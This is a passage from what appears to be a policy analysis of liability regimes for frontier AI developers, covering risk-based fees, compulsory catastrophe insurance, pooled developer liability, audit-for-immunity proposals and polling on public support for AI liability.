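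To set the fee, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers. Each would estimate the risk and predict what the others would answer. Respondents would earn a bonus if their answer turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. If they expected 20 per cent of the panel to call a disaster likely and 35 per cent did, those 35 per cent would earn the bonus. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, as long as nearly everyone else does too.

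Developers have a reason to understate the risk of their own models, so Trout would ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Developers could still raise their rivals' fees by overstating the risk of the rivals' models, so Trout would include enough independent experts to outnumber the developers.

The way the fee would vary is a bigger problem. Trout complains that the old nuclear indemnity fees depended on a reactor's power output and so gave owners no reason to run it more carefully. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Two developers with the same adjusted computing power would pay the same fee, even if one took far more care. The fee also has to depend on each developer's precautions, so somebody has to inspect them.

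Trout would spend the revenue on safety research and give the most to projects that many developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project with one backer giving $4 million would get nothing from the government, while one with four backers giving $1 million each would get $12 million. The formula is sensible because safety research helps every developer, and each would prefer the others to pay for it.

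The promise of payment would be worthless after a disaster that killed most of humanity, as Trout admits. The fee could still make developers more careful, because they would pay it in advance.

#### Compulsory insurance

A fee or premium also helps with developers' overconfidence. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) points out that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. The threat of lawsuits in ten years won't worry such developers much, but a large premium this year might.

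Trout would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, make nobody else liable, and cap what they owe. He argues that the cap need not weaken deterrence if it is higher than what the developer could have paid anyway. A developer with $30 billion in assets and no insurance can lose at most $30 billion. If the cap were $200 billion and the developer had to insure up to that amount, its premium would reflect up to $200 billion of harm.

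This is correct in theory, but at present nobody could supply the insurance. A $200 billion requirement would take 4,000 of the largest policies sold today. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil was to propose insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities. These would be easier to introduce, since developers of weaker models could meet them while the insurance market grew.

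Insurers would also have to set premiums that reflect safety before there were enough accidents to learn from. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test each system directly, much as cars are crash-tested, measuring how often it fails in normal use and how badly it behaves when experts try to break it. Nuclear insurers already vary premiums by up to about 40 per cent according to engineers' inspections, so the idea is plausible.

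#### Payments pooled among developers

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, based on its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. If a developer caused $60 billion of damage and could pay only $20 billion, the others would owe $40 billion, and one judged to carry 30 per cent of the remaining risk would pay $12 billion.

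To limit moral hazard, Friedman would usually require the responsible firm to run out of money before anyone else pays. The other firms would also have a reason to watch each other. The nuclear industry offers some evidence that such monitoring works. According to Trout, when warnings about a utility were once ignored, the industry's inspection body took them to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job as a result.

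However, Friedman's formula would charge a popular, careful developer more than a small, reckless one, because it measures size rather than care. A disaster at one AI company would also probably cut the value of them all, so the handful of firms sharing the debt might be in trouble at the same time. And the scheme couldn't work alongside SB 3444, because if the law excuses the developer that caused the disaster, there is no debt for the others to share.

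#### Immunity in return for outside audits

Illinois has enacted a law that requires independent audits but grants no immunity, and it has considered granting immunity without requiring audits. A compromise would give immunity only to developers that passed an audit. In one version, the government would license private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

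An audit would answer the last of the five questions, but a pass-or-fail test is a crude substitute for liability. A developer that had already passed would gain no further legal protection by spending another $20 million to halve its risk. If several bodies offered certificates, developers could choose the most lenient one. Trout and colleagues, who favour certification, warn against granting "blanket immunity" in exchange for it. They point out that auditors usually lose nothing when they miss a danger, whereas insurers lose money.

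*Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the new Illinois audits will examine developers' safety practices. A developer can follow good practices and still release a dangerous model, so an auditor would also need to test the model itself. If legislators want an immunity deal anyway, they could make the certificate expire every few months, publish the reasons for withdrawing one, and limit the immunity to harm above what the developer can insure, so that most victims would still have a claim.

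### Would the public notice?

Polls show that most American voters want AI companies to be liable for harm. Demand Progress' *Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to Move Fast and Break People* reports that 62 per cent of 1,700 registered voters polled in September 2025 said people harmed by false, misleading or illegal AI recommendations should be able to hold the companies liable. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* put support for liability at 73 per cent in an older poll. Both groups campaign for tighter rules. Neither figure measures whether voters would still support liability if it raised prices or kept products off the market.

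Voters also seem to support outside testing of AI. Public Citizen (2026), another campaign group, cites a Gallup survey in which 72 per cent of adults said independent experts should test AI for safety.

None of these polls isolates the effect of a liability rule on people's trust in AI or their use of it. Someone can think companies should pay for the harm they cause and still use a chatbot every day without knowing whether its maker would pay. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, but it tests whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing or banning AI, rather than whether rules affect trust. The closest experiments, on lawnmowers and cars, found that people prefer products whose makers are liable.

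Businesses may respond to the shields more than the public does, because a finance director is far more likely than a chatbot user to read an exclusion clause. About 60 per cent of business leaders in one survey said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors, according to Trout and colleagues. In a Geneva Association survey, more than 90 per cent wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. However, the Geneva Association represents insurers, and respondents did not have to pay what they said they would.

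An AI company could test the effect on ordinary users fairly cheaply. It could promise full compensation for injuries caused by the product to a random half of its new subscribers, and tell the other half what its current terms say. Within each group, it could give half the subscribers a true report of a low error rate on one task, such as recipes, and the other half a true report of a high error rate on another, such as drug doses. If the promise increased use for drug doses as much as for recipes, it would be creating trust that the product's reliability did not justify. If the promise led people to check the error rate, or increased use only where the product was reliable, supporters of guarantees would have their first direct evidence from AI.
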